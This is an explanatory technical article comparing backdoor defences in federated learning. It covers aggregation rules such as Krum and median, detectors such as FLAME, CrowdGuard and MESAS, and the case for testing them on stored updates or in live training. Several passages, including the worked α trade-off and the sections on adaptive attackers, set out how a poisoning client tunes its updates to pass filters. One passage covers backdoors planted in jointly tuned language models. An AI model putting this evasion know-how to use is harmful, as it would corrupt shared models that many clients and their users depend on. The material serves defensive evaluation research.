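# Testing backdoor defences in federated learning during live training

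## How federated training, backdoors and defences work

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or institutions holding them. A central server keeps the shared model. The clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks, train copies of it on their own records and send back only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for data such as the photos people take and the text they type on their phones, which are often too private or too large to collect in one place.

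Because the server cannot see the clients' private training data, it cannot check the data and has to take each client's contribution more or less on trust. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one dishonest client could exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, in the model that all the clients share.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In round t the server holds a model w(t), which is a long list of numbers (the weights), and draws a random subset of the clients. Each selected client receives a copy, trains it on local data for a few passes and ends with slightly different weights. It sends the server the difference between its weights and w(t), and this difference is the client update. The server merges the updates with an aggregation rule and adds the result to the shared model:

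w(t+1) = w(t) + η · Agg(accepted updates)

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how much of the merged update the server applies. The formula follows *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020), except that the aggregation rule here receives only the accepted updates rather than every update, since a defence may reject some.

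The usual aggregation rule is federated averaging (FedAvg). McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of examples it holds. Many backdoor experiments instead weight all clients equally, and *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this stops a malicious client from gaining influence by overstating the size of its dataset. FedAvg is also the norm outside the laboratory. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated platforms from industry and academia. All of them offer FedAvg, but only three list a rule designed to withstand malicious updates.

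For example, ten selected clients might be training a model with a single weight, currently 1.00, with η = 1. Nine honest clients send updates of 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, which average 0.10 and would alone move the weight to 1.10. The tenth client is malicious and sends −1.90. The average of all ten is then −0.10 and the weight falls to 0.90, so a single client has reversed the direction of the step. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one client that knows the other updates can make the result any value it chooses.

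Simulations are often far smaller than real federated systems. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) put a realistic phone deployment at ten million clients or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 of them in each round. Dao and colleagues use 100 clients for their standard image tasks and select ten.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoored model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs that contain a particular feature, called the trigger. Ozdayi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells cars from planes. The attacker puts an invented brand logo on some pictures of blue cars and labels those pictures as planes. The trained model may then recognise blue cars correctly unless the picture contains the logo.

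Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, whose triggers are features that occur naturally in the input, such as a racing stripe on a car or the opening words of a sentence, so nobody has to tamper with the input when the model is used. Dao and colleagues sort the triggers in current attacks into four kinds: a fixed pattern, a pattern that the attacker optimises against the current model, a pattern split among several malicious clients, and edge cases, which are inputs of a kind that rarely appears in normal training.

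An attacker can get the backdoor into the shared model in two ways. In data poisoning, the client trains as instructed but on doctored examples. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training procedure and can alter its objective or change the update before sending it. Model poisoning is much stronger. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor with model poisoning, compared with 400 using data poisoning alone.

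Poisoned data can still be harder to spot. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested defences on language models that clients jointly tune to follow instructions. Krum (explained below) and the filter FreqFed blocked the backdoor when most clients were clean. They failed when poisoned examples were spread thinly across many clients, because each update then looked normal to a defence that searches for individual suspicious clients.

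### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 belong to the target class. The tester adds the trigger to the other 900, and if the model assigns 810 of them to the target class, the ASR is 90%. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean test inputs, which don't contain the trigger. A competent attacker barely changes this accuracy, so testing the model on clean inputs will not reveal the backdoor.

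Interpreting an ASR requires a baseline from a model that has not been poisoned. Dao and colleagues found that triggers optimised against the model reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, before the attacker had poisoned anything. The trigger pattern already resembled the target class closely enough to fool a clean model, so part of a measured ASR may not come from the backdoor.

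A defence that rejects updates is also measured by its detection rate, or recall, which is the share of malicious updates it rejects, and its false rejection rate, which is the share of honest updates it rejects. If a filter in the ten-client example rejected the malicious −1.90 along with the honest 0.13 and 0.14, its detection rate for the round would be 100% and its false rejection rate would be 2 in 9, or 22%. The remaining seven updates average 0.09, so the weight would go to 1.09 instead of 1.10.

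That is a small loss for one round, but a filter can reduce accuracy much more. Dao and colleagues ran the detector BackdoorIndicator in rounds with no attacker present, using FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that keeps each writer's samples together. The detector's false alarm rate was 99.1%, and the model ended at 61.3% accuracy, compared with 74.8% under FedAvg. In the same comparison, Multi-Krum, a filtering version of Krum, had a false alarm rate of zero, largely because Dao and colleagues give the server the number of malicious updates in each round, which real servers do not get. When that number is zero, the server has no reason to reject any updates.

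### Where defences act

Defences can intervene at four points in the round.

Client-side defences change how honest clients train. Under local differential privacy, for example, clients add random noise to their updates before sending them, to weaken any backdoor a malicious client is trying to insert into the model. This protection depends on clients agreeing to adopt a new training procedure.

Filters examine the incoming updates before aggregation and reject suspicious ones, usually by clustering the updates or measuring the distances between them. FLAME clusters the updates directly, while DeepSight first inspects the clients' models for signs of a backdoor. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past ones and flags clients whose updates differ from the prediction. It is therefore a stateful defence, meaning that its decisions depend on records from earlier rounds. All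 these filters need to see individual updates, which they cannot do under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with something that a few extreme values cannot drag far. Six such rules work as follows; the definitions of the median and the trimmed mean come from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*:

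- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each weight separately, the middle value among all the updates.
- The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.
- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f the number of malicious ones assumed, and keeps only the update with the lowest score.
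- Norm clipping shrinks any update whose overall length (its norm) exceeds a limit M down to that limit, and then averages.
- Robust learning rate, from Ozdayi and colleagues, counts for each weight how many clients want to raise it and how many to lower it, and reverses the server's step wherever the majority is too thin.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, on the theory that colluding attackers resemble one another.

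Four of these rules give the following results on the ten updates from the example, with FedAvg for comparison.

| Aggregation rule | Merged update | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 0.095 | 1.095 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Norm clipping, M = 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

All four rules keep the step pointing in the right direction, but −1.90 is an easy outlier to handle. A malicious update of 0.06 would fall among the honest ones. Dao and colleagues give this as the reason why median and trimmed mean fail against attackers who poison only part of their data and return over many rounds. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum were also originally designed to make training converge on a good model when some machines send bad updates, and a backdoored model can still converge. Krum's guarantee holds only if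 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most three malicious clients among ten, and if honest updates are independent draws from one distribution.

Norm clipping shrinks an update that is too long. The server can instead reject the update, which is a form of filtering. Sun and colleagues observe that the choice makes no difference against an attacker who knows the limit and always stays within it. They tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round and one attacker in every round. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, while a limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise.

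The last group of defences works on the merged model after aggregation. *CRFL* (2021), for instance, clips the model's weights and adds noise to them. A server that holds clean data could also prune or repair the model, though Dao and colleagues regard such data as contrary to the privacy promise of federated learning. *FAROS* (2026) uses only the three server-side groups and leaves out the client-side one. The boundaries between the groups are loose, since an aggregation rule like Krum amounts to rejecting every update except one.

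### Clients whose data differ

Most of these methods look for updates that differ from the rest, but honest clients' updates also differ because their data does. For example, people photograph different things and have different handwriting. Client datasets that differ in distribution are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining property of federated learning.

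Some datasets already divide into clients with different data, such as handwriting sorted by writer. Otherwise experimenters split a standard dataset unevenly, most often using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions whose unevenness is controlled by a parameter α. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, gave each of 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images and drew each client's class mix from Dir(αp), where p is the overall mix, here 10% for each class. As α approaches infinity every client's mix approaches p, and as α approaches 0 each client holds a single class.

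Two images picked at random from one client would belong to the same class 10% of the time if all clients had the same mix of classes. The figure is about 11% on average at α = 100 and 70% at α = 0.5.

The meaning of α = 0.5 varies between papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α instead of dividing it among the classes. With ten classes, 0.5 under that convention equals 5 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues, and the 70% drops to 25%. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) splits each class among the clients, so clients also end up with different amounts of data. Two defences tested at α = 0.5 may therefore have faced clients with quite differently distributed data. Dao and colleagues also found different values of α in the backdoor literature (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9).

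*FedSurrogate* (2026) argues that Krum's guarantees no longer hold when ordinary variation among honest clients looks like an attack. It also argues that many later detectors reject so many honest updates in these conditions that main-task accuracy suffers.

### Why a live defence is hard to test

A defence influences the updates it has to process in the next round, because the server's decisions in round t determine w(t+1). Every client selected in round t+1 starts training from w(t+1), and its update is the difference between its final weights and w(t+1).

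In the ten-client example, suppose each honest client moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the value that best suits its own data. The client that sent 0.14 when the weight was 1.00 must then have a best value of 2.40. A tester uses a log recorded under plain FedAvg to score a filter that rejects any update larger than 0.145 in either direction. The filter catches the −1.90 update in round t. But the logged run had no filter, so the weight fell to 0.90, and the honest client sent 0.15 in round t+1. The filter rejects that update, and the tester records a false rejection.

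If the filter had been running, it would have kept the −1.90 update out of the model. The weight would have risen to 1.10, and the same client with the same data would have sent 0.13. The filter would have accepted that update, so the recorded error would not have occurred. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If a filter keeps rejecting an honest client with unusual data, the model stops learning from that client, and the client's later updates may stand out more than they would in any log made without the filter.

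The loop operates even without an attacker. Dao and colleagues start their defence experiments from a model trained under FedAvg, then train it further with the defence switched on before any attack begins, for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. They do this because a rule such as norm clipping limits how far the model moves in each round, which changes how far client updates lie from the model in later rounds. If the defence is stateful, its records change as well as the model. A malicious client that is selected again receives the new model and can adjust its next update to it.

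A stored-update test scores a detector on saved models or logged updates, and the detector's decisions don't affect later training. In a live-training test, the defence's decisions determine the model that the next round starts from.

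## The case for testing detectors on stored models and updates

A stored-update test measures how well a filter tells poisoned updates from honest ones at a fixed point in training.

### The procedure

1. The tester fixes a checkpoint, which is a copy of the shared model w(t) saved during an earlier training run.
2. Honest clients train from w(t) on their own data. Malicious clients train from the same w(t) and produce poisoned updates. The tester saves all the updates and labels each one honest or poisoned.
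3. The detector gives every update a suspicion score. Most detectors compare updates with one another, so they need a whole round at a time.
4. The tester chooses a threshold using only part of the collection. With 1,000 honest updates, for example, the threshold could be the score that 50 of them exceed, which sets the false rejection rate at about 5%.
5. The tester applies the threshold to the remaining updates and reports the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

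Some detectors set their own threshold in every round. Spectral, for example, flags every client whose score is above the round's average. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025), Spectral's false alarm rate averaged 23.2% on IID data and 25% on non-IID data. A rule like this will nearly always reject at least one client, even without an attacker, so the collection should include some rounds with no attacker.

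Papers also calculate detection and false positive rates over different units. *SAFELearning* (2021), a method for servers that see only the summed updates of small groups, calculates its detection rate over rounds and its false positive rate over groups. If three attackers each send a poisoned update in one round and a detector finds one of them, its detection rate for that round is 100% when calculated over rounds but 33% when calculated over poisoned updates.

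### How this differs from scanning a finished model

A better-known kind of test measures whether a scanner can tell if a finished model contains a backdoor. TrojAI, a US government research programme, worked on this problem. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes a tool that builds backdoored models for such tests and checks that each one performs well on clean inputs and responds to the trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), some clean models had natural weaknesses that resembled backdoors and led to false alarms.

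The scanner checks whether a model contains a backdoor, while a detector in federated learning checks whether a client's contribution is malicious. If the global model w(t) already contains a backdoor, an honest client that trains briefly from it will probably return a model that still has the backdoor. The detector should accept that client even though the scanner would be right to flag its model. Conversely, when several malicious clients each supply a fragment of the trigger, the detector should reject them even though each of their models may lack a complete backdoor.

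### Why testers use stored updates

In live training, two detectors start receiving different updates soon after they first disagree, because their decisions lead to different models. A gap between their final scores may then come from the detectors or from the models. With stored updates, every detector scores the same inputs, so the tester can compare their decisions one by one.

Repeating tests on stored updates also takes much less time. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) introduces FedMAST, a filter that combines several kinds of evidence about each update, including the client's past behaviour. The paper's 200-round runs on a small image model took 98.5 minutes on average without FedMAST and 107.4 minutes with it. At 98.5 minutes per run, comparing five detectors at four thresholds each would take 20 live runs and about 33 hours. One round takes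 about 30 seconds, so a tester could generate 100 rounds of stored updates in under an hour and reuse them for all 20 combinations.

Live results also fluctuate. When Subramanian and colleagues tested FLAME against a coordinated attack called 3DFed, the attack success rate averaged 85% over the last 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. A small improvement to a detector would be hard to see in a run like that.

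### What CrowdGuard's results rest on

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best detection figures in this literature. The defence sends each client's trained model to the other clients, which run it on their own data inside secure hardware and look for unusual activity in its hidden layers. The clients vote on which models are poisoned. The server combines the votes, removes the models it judges poisoned and averages the rest.

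The default test starts from a CIFAR-10 model at round 1,000. Twenty clients train from it, including nine attackers who train their models to stay close to the shared one. CrowdGuard rejected all nine poisoned models and none of the eleven honest ones. Rieger and colleagues compared it with other defences on this single round, measuring the merged model afterwards.

| Defence | Detection rate | False rejection rate | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
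|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CrowdGuard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 62.0% |
| Krum | 88.9% | 100% | 100% | 63.8% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 91.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Auror | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Median | – | – | 0% | 10.0% |

Krum keeps only one model, and here it kept a poisoned one. It rejected the other eight poisoned models, which gives it a respectable detection rate, but it also rejected all the honest ones, and the attack success rate was 100%. FoolsGold detected every attacker, but the resulting model was no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes.

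Auror splits the updates into two clusters and rejects the smaller one, but it rejected nothing in this round, so it should have produced the same model as no defence. Its main-task accuracy is nevertheless almost seven points higher. The Auror and no-defence rows may come from different sets of trained models. If so, the comparison loses some of the control that makes a stored-update test attractive.

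Nine poisoned models are also a small sample. A detector that misses a quarter of all poisoned updates would catch nine out of nine about 7.5% of the time, if its errors were independent. Rieger and colleagues partly address this by changing one setting at a time. They tried 22 ways of concentrating the clients' data on one or two classes, with nine attackers each time. Across the resulting 198 poisoned models, they report no misses and no false rejections. This is much stronger evidence, although the tests all used the same checkpoint and attack method.

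Two other experiments go beyond a single round from a well-trained model. In the first, training began from random weights. CrowdGuard accepted every model in round 0, including the poisoned ones, but the backdoor did not take hold. From round 1 onwards, it detected every poisoned model with no false rejections. (The results table contradicts the text on round 0. It lists 100% detection and 100% false rejection, which would mean that CrowdGuard rejected every model.) The second experiment compared CrowdGuard with BaFFLe, which checks the merged model against earlier ones and so needs several rounds of history. The experiment started from round 100 and gave BaFFLe 30 rounds without attacks to build that history. BaFFLe still ended with an ASR of 80%, while CrowdGuard again made no errors and had an ASR of 0%.

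CrowdGuard includes some evidence from continued training, but its main comparison uses a round-1,000 model, and most of the variations start from one.

Stored inputs can help to locate a fault, as a test of CrowdGuard's voting step shows. Rieger and colleagues took the votes from the default round, altered a few and applied different counting rules to the resulting set. In one case, the nine malicious clients voted to accept everything and one of the eleven honest clients overlooked a poisoned model. A simple majority vote let that model through, while CrowdGuard's two-stage clustering still rejected all nine poisoned models. Since the votes were identical, the difference could only have come from the counting rule.

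### What the rates mean over 300 rounds

Suppose a detector scores 95% detection and 10% false rejection on stored updates, and a server then uses it for 300 rounds with ten clients per round, one of them malicious on average. If the rates hold, the totals are:

- 300 poisoned updates, of which the server accepts about 15
- 2,700 honest updates, of which it rejects about 270

Whether 15 poisoned updates are enough for a backdoor depends on when they arrive and how quickly the model forgets them. As a rough illustration, suppose each accepted poisoned update adds one unit of strength to the backdoor and each round of training removes a tenth of the existing strength. If the 15 updates arrive 20 rounds apart, the total never exceeds 1.14 units. If they arrive in consecutive rounds, it reaches 7.9, but if those rounds are at the start of training, almost nothing remains by round 300. If the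 model forgets only 1% per round, even the evenly spaced updates build up to 5.2 units, although the detector's error rates are the same in all these cases.

Real forgetting rates also vary widely. Dao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with a fixed trigger for 300 rounds, after which the attack success rate was 58.2% under FedAvg aggregation and 59.5% under median aggregation. Once the attack stopped, the rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under FedAvg but for only six under the median.

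Subramanian and colleagues report error rates and ASR from the same live runs, so their results can be used to check the example. With one attacker in each of 200 rounds, FedMAST received 200 poisoned updates and accepted 3.5% of them, or seven. It also rejected 16.3% of the honest updates, roughly 290 out of 1,800. ASR averaged 2.6% over the last 100 rounds and main-task accuracy stayed near 95%, so errors on roughly the scale of the example did little harm. However, FedMAST switches from averaging to the median in rounds it flags as suspicious, which may have weakened the poisoned updates it accepted.

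The same paper's results for FLAME are less reassuring, because FLAME rejected a larger share of poisoned updates from the attack that succeeded more often. Against a trigger split among four malicious clients per round, it accepted 15.75% of poisoned updates and the ASR was 89.5%. Against CovertLayers, an attack that concentrates on the layers most important to the backdoor, it accepted 40.6% and the ASR was 26.2%.

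Timing mattered for FedMAST as well. In a run where poisoning began in round 1 and FedMAST had no stored history, it accepted the first two poisoned updates and rejected the remaining 98, for a detection rate of 98%. The ASR was about 20% in those first two rounds, though some of that could be the rate a clean model would show so early in training. If FedMAST had instead accepted two poisoned updates in the last two rounds, they would have gone into the finished model.

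Most of the 270 lost honest updates may also come from a few clients, since honest clients with unusual data tend to be flagged repeatedly. The 95% and 10% figures were measured at one checkpoint, and the detector's decisions can change them once it is running.

### Stored updates as a first screen

Defenders of stored-update tests can accept all this and still want to run one first. If poisoned and honest updates receive nearly the same scores at a checkpoint, no threshold will separate them, and putting the detector into a live system seems unlikely to help. A stored-update test takes little computing and could save days of work on a detector that has little chance of succeeding.

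Live results give some support to testing detectors on stored updates, because filters that miss most poisoned updates usually fail to stop the backdoor. In the fixed-trigger attack that Dao and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 83% of poisoned updates and held the attack success rate (ASR) to 12.2%, though it had the advantage of being given the number of poisoned updates. FLDetector caught 20%, and the ASR was 51.9%. FLAME caught 11.5%, and the ASR was 84.2%, higher than the 58.2% without any defence.

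However, the screen has to use both the false-positive and false-negative rates. In the same experiment, BackdoorIndicator caught 66.6% of the poisoned updates, but the attack success rate (ASR) was still 81.6%. It rejected about eight honest updates for every poisoned one, so few honest updates remained to dilute the poisoned ones that got through.

A detector that would work live can also fail on a single stored round, because some detectors need evidence from several rounds. One part of FedMAST tracks small changes in a client's updates and doesn't flag the client until it has appeared five times. With ten out of 100 clients selected per round, that takes about 50 rounds on average. Subramanian and colleagues tested it against an attack that aligns its updates with honest ones layer by layer. The full version caught 99.7% of the poisoned updates, while a version that used the same kind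 of evidence one round at a time and ignored the direction of the changes caught 34.6%. A tester could replay a log of many rounds instead, but the log would come from a model trained without FedMAST.

A larger gap in the argument is that some defences suppress a backdoor without identifying who planted it. Norm clipping and robust learning rate reject no clients, so they have no detection rate. Yet Dao and colleagues found that when attackers on CIFAR-10 poisoned a single round with greatly enlarged updates, both rules kept the attack success rate at 0%, compared with 99.4% under FedAvg.

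*BoBa* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) falls between these rules and a filter. It estimates the mix of classes each client holds, groups clients with similar data and counts how often each client's update is the nearest neighbour of another's. Clients with higher counts receive more weight in the average, but no client's weight falls to zero. Over 60 live rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the ASR was at most 0.3% for each of six attacks, compared with 11.4% to 82.8% under FedAvg. For stored updates, the share of total weight that goes to malicious clients would be a better measure than the number of rejections, because counting rejections would require adding a cut-off, which would make it a different defence. Jiang and colleagues plot the weights that malicious clients receive.

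Rieger and colleagues argue that identifying malicious clients still matters, because a server that cannot identify them cannot exclude them. They can then keep trying, and the defence has to succeed every time. Norm clipping stopped the single-round attack completely, but when Dao and colleagues let attackers with a fixed trigger return over 300 rounds, the attack success rate was 48.9%, not far below the 58.2% under FedAvg.

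## The case for testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A server operator typically runs one defence for hundreds of rounds, which gives attackers time to study it. If its designers have published the method, an attacker can build a copy, try many attacks on it in private and use only the one that works. A high detection rate against attacks designed without regard to the defence is therefore weak evidence of how well it will detect attacks designed to evade it.

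Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, tested FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 with nine malicious clients out of 20. Against attackers who ignored the defence, it removed every poisoned model, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.85%, the same as if only honest clients had taken part. Poisoning more of their data did not help the attackers. But FoolsGold compares clients only by the last layer of their models, and when the attackers made that layer look like an honest client's, the ASR rose to 63.5%, the same as for that attack with no defence.

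Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker will also withstand weaker ones. They take their standard from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows how a scheme works.

### What the attacker may know

Adaptive attackers differ in how much they know about the defence, and test results mean little unless the tester states how much the attacker knew. The table lists levels of knowledge from least to most.

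| The attacker knows | What this makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | Choosing an attack for its strength alone | The attacks that FoolsGold stopped |
| The algorithm | Aiming at the quantities the defence measures, while guessing its thresholds | The attacker that Subramanian and colleagues built against FedMAST |
| Its parameters | Staying just inside a known limit | An attacker who knows the limit used in norm clipping |
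| The honest clients' updates | Checking how an update will compare with the others before sending it | The attacker in Fenaux and colleagues |
| The defence's current internal state | Predicting decisions that depend on earlier rounds | Subramanian and colleagues leave this to future work |

Krauß and Dmitrienko's attackers fall between the fourth row and the two rows above it. They know the server's code and the details of the defence, but they don't see the honest updates. They can still estimate those updates by first training a captured client honestly on its own data and measuring the result. The estimate is better when the clients' data are similar.

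The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because Krum has no equivalent of a key, which stays secret when everything else is known. Anyone with the algorithm, its settings and the round's updates can calculate which update Krum will keep. A stateful defence such as FedMAST also uses private records, so "full information" about one round is incomplete. But the server builds those records from client updates, including the attacker's own, so an attacker who had seen every update since the start could in principle reconstruct most of them.

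### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker who wants to avoid detection has two aims that pull against each other. The usual way of writing this down gives each aim a cost and minimises the weighted sum:

total cost = α · (cost on the main task and the backdoor) + (1 − α) · (penalty for looking unusual)

The weight α, which is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter of the same name, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the attacker ignores the defence. As α falls, the update looks more ordinary and the backdoor gets weaker.

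In the ten-client example, suppose the best update for the backdoor is −1.90, the penalty is lowest at the honest average of 0.10, and the backdoor loss and the penalty each grow with the square of the distance from those values. The best compromise is then an update of 0.10 − 2α, so the attacker sends −1.90 when α = 1 and −0.90 when α = 0.5. The filter from the earlier example stops both, because it rejects anything larger than 0.145 in either direction.

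With α = 0.12 the update is −0.14, which the filter accepts. The ten updates average 0.076, so the weight goes to 1.076 instead of 1.10, its value without the attacker. The attack leaves the weight 0.024 lower, compared with 0.20 lower if there were no filter and the attacker sent −1.90.

A test using only the −1.90 update would give this filter a perfect score. The test with the informed attacker is more useful because it measures how much harm the filter lets through in each round. Whether 0.024 per round is harmless depends on how many rounds the attacker gets and how strongly the honest clients' updates counteract the attacker's.

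On this view, a defence succeeds if no value of α gives the attacker both a working backdoor and an update that gets past the defence. Krauß and Dmitrienko call the attacker's position an "adversarial dilemma", a term they take from earlier work.

### Several measurements at once

A defence can try to restrict an attacker further by applying several tests to each update. If the server rejects any update that fails even one test, adding a test can only narrow the range of updates an attacker can get accepted. The range narrows most when passing one test makes it harder to pass another.

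Krauß and Dmitrienko built their own defence, MESAS, on this idea. It takes six measurements of each client's model, both for the whole model and for every layer:

- the Euclidean distance from the shared model
- the cosine distance from the shared model, which depends on direction
- the number of weights that training increased
- the variance of the weights
- the largest change to any weight
- the smallest change to any weight that changed at all

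For each measurement, MESAS uses statistical tests to check whether the values above the median are spread in the same way as the values below it. If they aren't, it splits the clients into two clusters and rejects the smaller one. It repeats this until the tests find no significant difference. The method assumes that most clients are honest.

The measurements are linked, so an attacker who corrects one can disturb another. Shrinking an update to a normal length also changes the cosine distance, because MESAS measures the angle between whole models rather than between updates. Spreading the weights to restore a normal variance may leave a few extreme values, which show up in the largest change. The count of increased weights is also hard to control through training, because neural networks learn by following gradients and a count has no gradient to follow when it does not change as a weight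 moves slightly.

In the FoolsGold experiment above, MESAS held the ASR to 1.95%. When the attackers matched the Euclidean distance of honest models, the ASR was 1.85% with MESAS, 95.8% with Multi-Krum and 83.7% with plain averaging. These figures come from a single aggregation on a model already trained for 50 clean rounds, so they have the same limits as a stored-update test. Krauß and Dmitrienko also ran MESAS live for 100 rounds from a randomly initialised model and report that the ASR and main-task accuracy stayed close to their levels without an attack.

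The developers of MESAS tried to beat it themselves. They matched honest clients on both distances and on the largest and smallest changes, but the variance and the count then exposed the attack. In a few experiments they also matched the variance, but this greatly reduced main-task accuracy. They never matched the count. They concede that there may be a better way to meet several conditions at once.

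The count may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Fenaux and colleagues point out that when a defence's own score has no usable gradient, an attacker can train against a smooth substitute. They expect their approach would defeat MESAS but didn't test this, and they report that the MESAS code is not public.

Extra measurements also make a defence reject more honest updates when nobody is attacking. If six independent tests each rejected 2% of honest updates, together they would reject 11.4%, and testing every layer separately would add more chances for a false alarm. The designer must then loosen each test or require several to agree before rejecting an update, and either change makes the defence easier to evade.

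### What "adaptive" has meant

Researchers have used "adaptive" to describe attackers with very different abilities. Two overlapping groups tried to settle the definition in papers from 2023 and 2024.

Krauß and Dmitrienko distinguish a "classical" from a "strong" adaptive adversary. The classical adversary adds a penalty for the defence it faces to its training loss, weighted by a fixed α, a method that goes back to Bagdasaryan and colleagues. This works badly when the defence uses several measurements, because the penalties can differ greatly in size. For example, if the main loss is 10 and the two penalties are 1 and 0.0001, training barely reduces the second penalty, although it might be the one that exposes the attacker. The strong adversary first puts all the losses on the same scale. It can also keep chosen parts of its model at benign values and use any known poisoning method.

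The second definition comes from *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, which Krauß, König and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024. They object to a fixed α because a tester has to try many values and still cannot tell whether a better one exists. They also object to penalising distance from a single target, because the penalty continues to alter an update that already looks normal. Honest clients' updates are spread over a range, and the attacker's update only needs to fall somewhere within it. They therefore define adaptation as a list of conditions. Each measurement must fall within the range that the attacker's own honestly trained models cover, and how strongly each condition is enforced varies during training. Their attacker evaded a clustering filter, FoolsGold, Krum and Multi-Krum, but they did not test MESAS.

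Under the 2023 definition, a tester whose attack fails cannot easily tell whether the defence was strong or α was poorly chosen. Under the 2024 definition, the tester can check whether the malicious model met the conditions. If it did and the server still rejected it, the defence must be detecting something outside the listed conditions. If the model did not meet them, the conditions may conflict with the backdoor, or the training method may not have been good enough.

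Both papers define the attacker mainly by how well it optimises, and give it roughly the same knowledge. The more recent work defines the attacker mainly by what it knows. Two papers can therefore both report robustness to adaptive attackers when one tested a skilful attacker with limited information and the other tested a less skilful attacker with more information.

### An attacker with full information

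Fenaux and colleagues give their attacker more knowledge than the other three papers do. In every round, the attacker knows the aggregation algorithm, the algorithm's parameters and every honest client's update before it sends its own. Its malicious clients can also work together.

Their theory explains why a single defence should fail against an attacker who knows it. It sorts attacks by δ, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filters and robust aggregation rules, called the "anvil", work well when δ is large, because the malicious updates stand out or exceed a limit. The "hammer" is a defence that repairs the merged model afterwards, for example by training it further on clean data. It works well when δ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor disappears before the repair damages the rest of the model.

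Suppose that a filter stops every attack with δ above 5 and that repair removes every backdoor with δ below 3. An attacker facing only the filter can use any δ up to 5, and one facing only the repair can use any δ from 3 upwards. With both in place, the attacker is left with the gap from 3 to 5. If repair removed every backdoor with δ below 6, there would be no gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap.

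The repair step adapts a method called super-fine-tuning, which retrains a model on clean data while varying the learning rate. The original method often wrecked models trained by federated learning, so the adapted version limits the size of each training step. The server needs 2,000 clean images, fewer than the 2,400 an average client holds. A deployment whose server has no clean data cannot use this defence.

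In the main experiment, 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues tested six filters and aggregation rules, first alone and then followed by fine-tuning. One, Multi-Metrics, scores each model by three kinds of distance from the others and keeps the best-scoring 30%. Another, median of means, divides the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. All figures are averages over three runs.

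| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | ASR alone, with eight | Malicious clients needed with fine-tuning | ASR with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 98.25% | more than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 1 | 99.98% | more than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99.30% | more than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 99.97% | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
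| Median of means | 2 | 99.99% | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |
| Median of means, repeated ten times | 2 | 99.98% | 2 | 94.26% | 81.18% |

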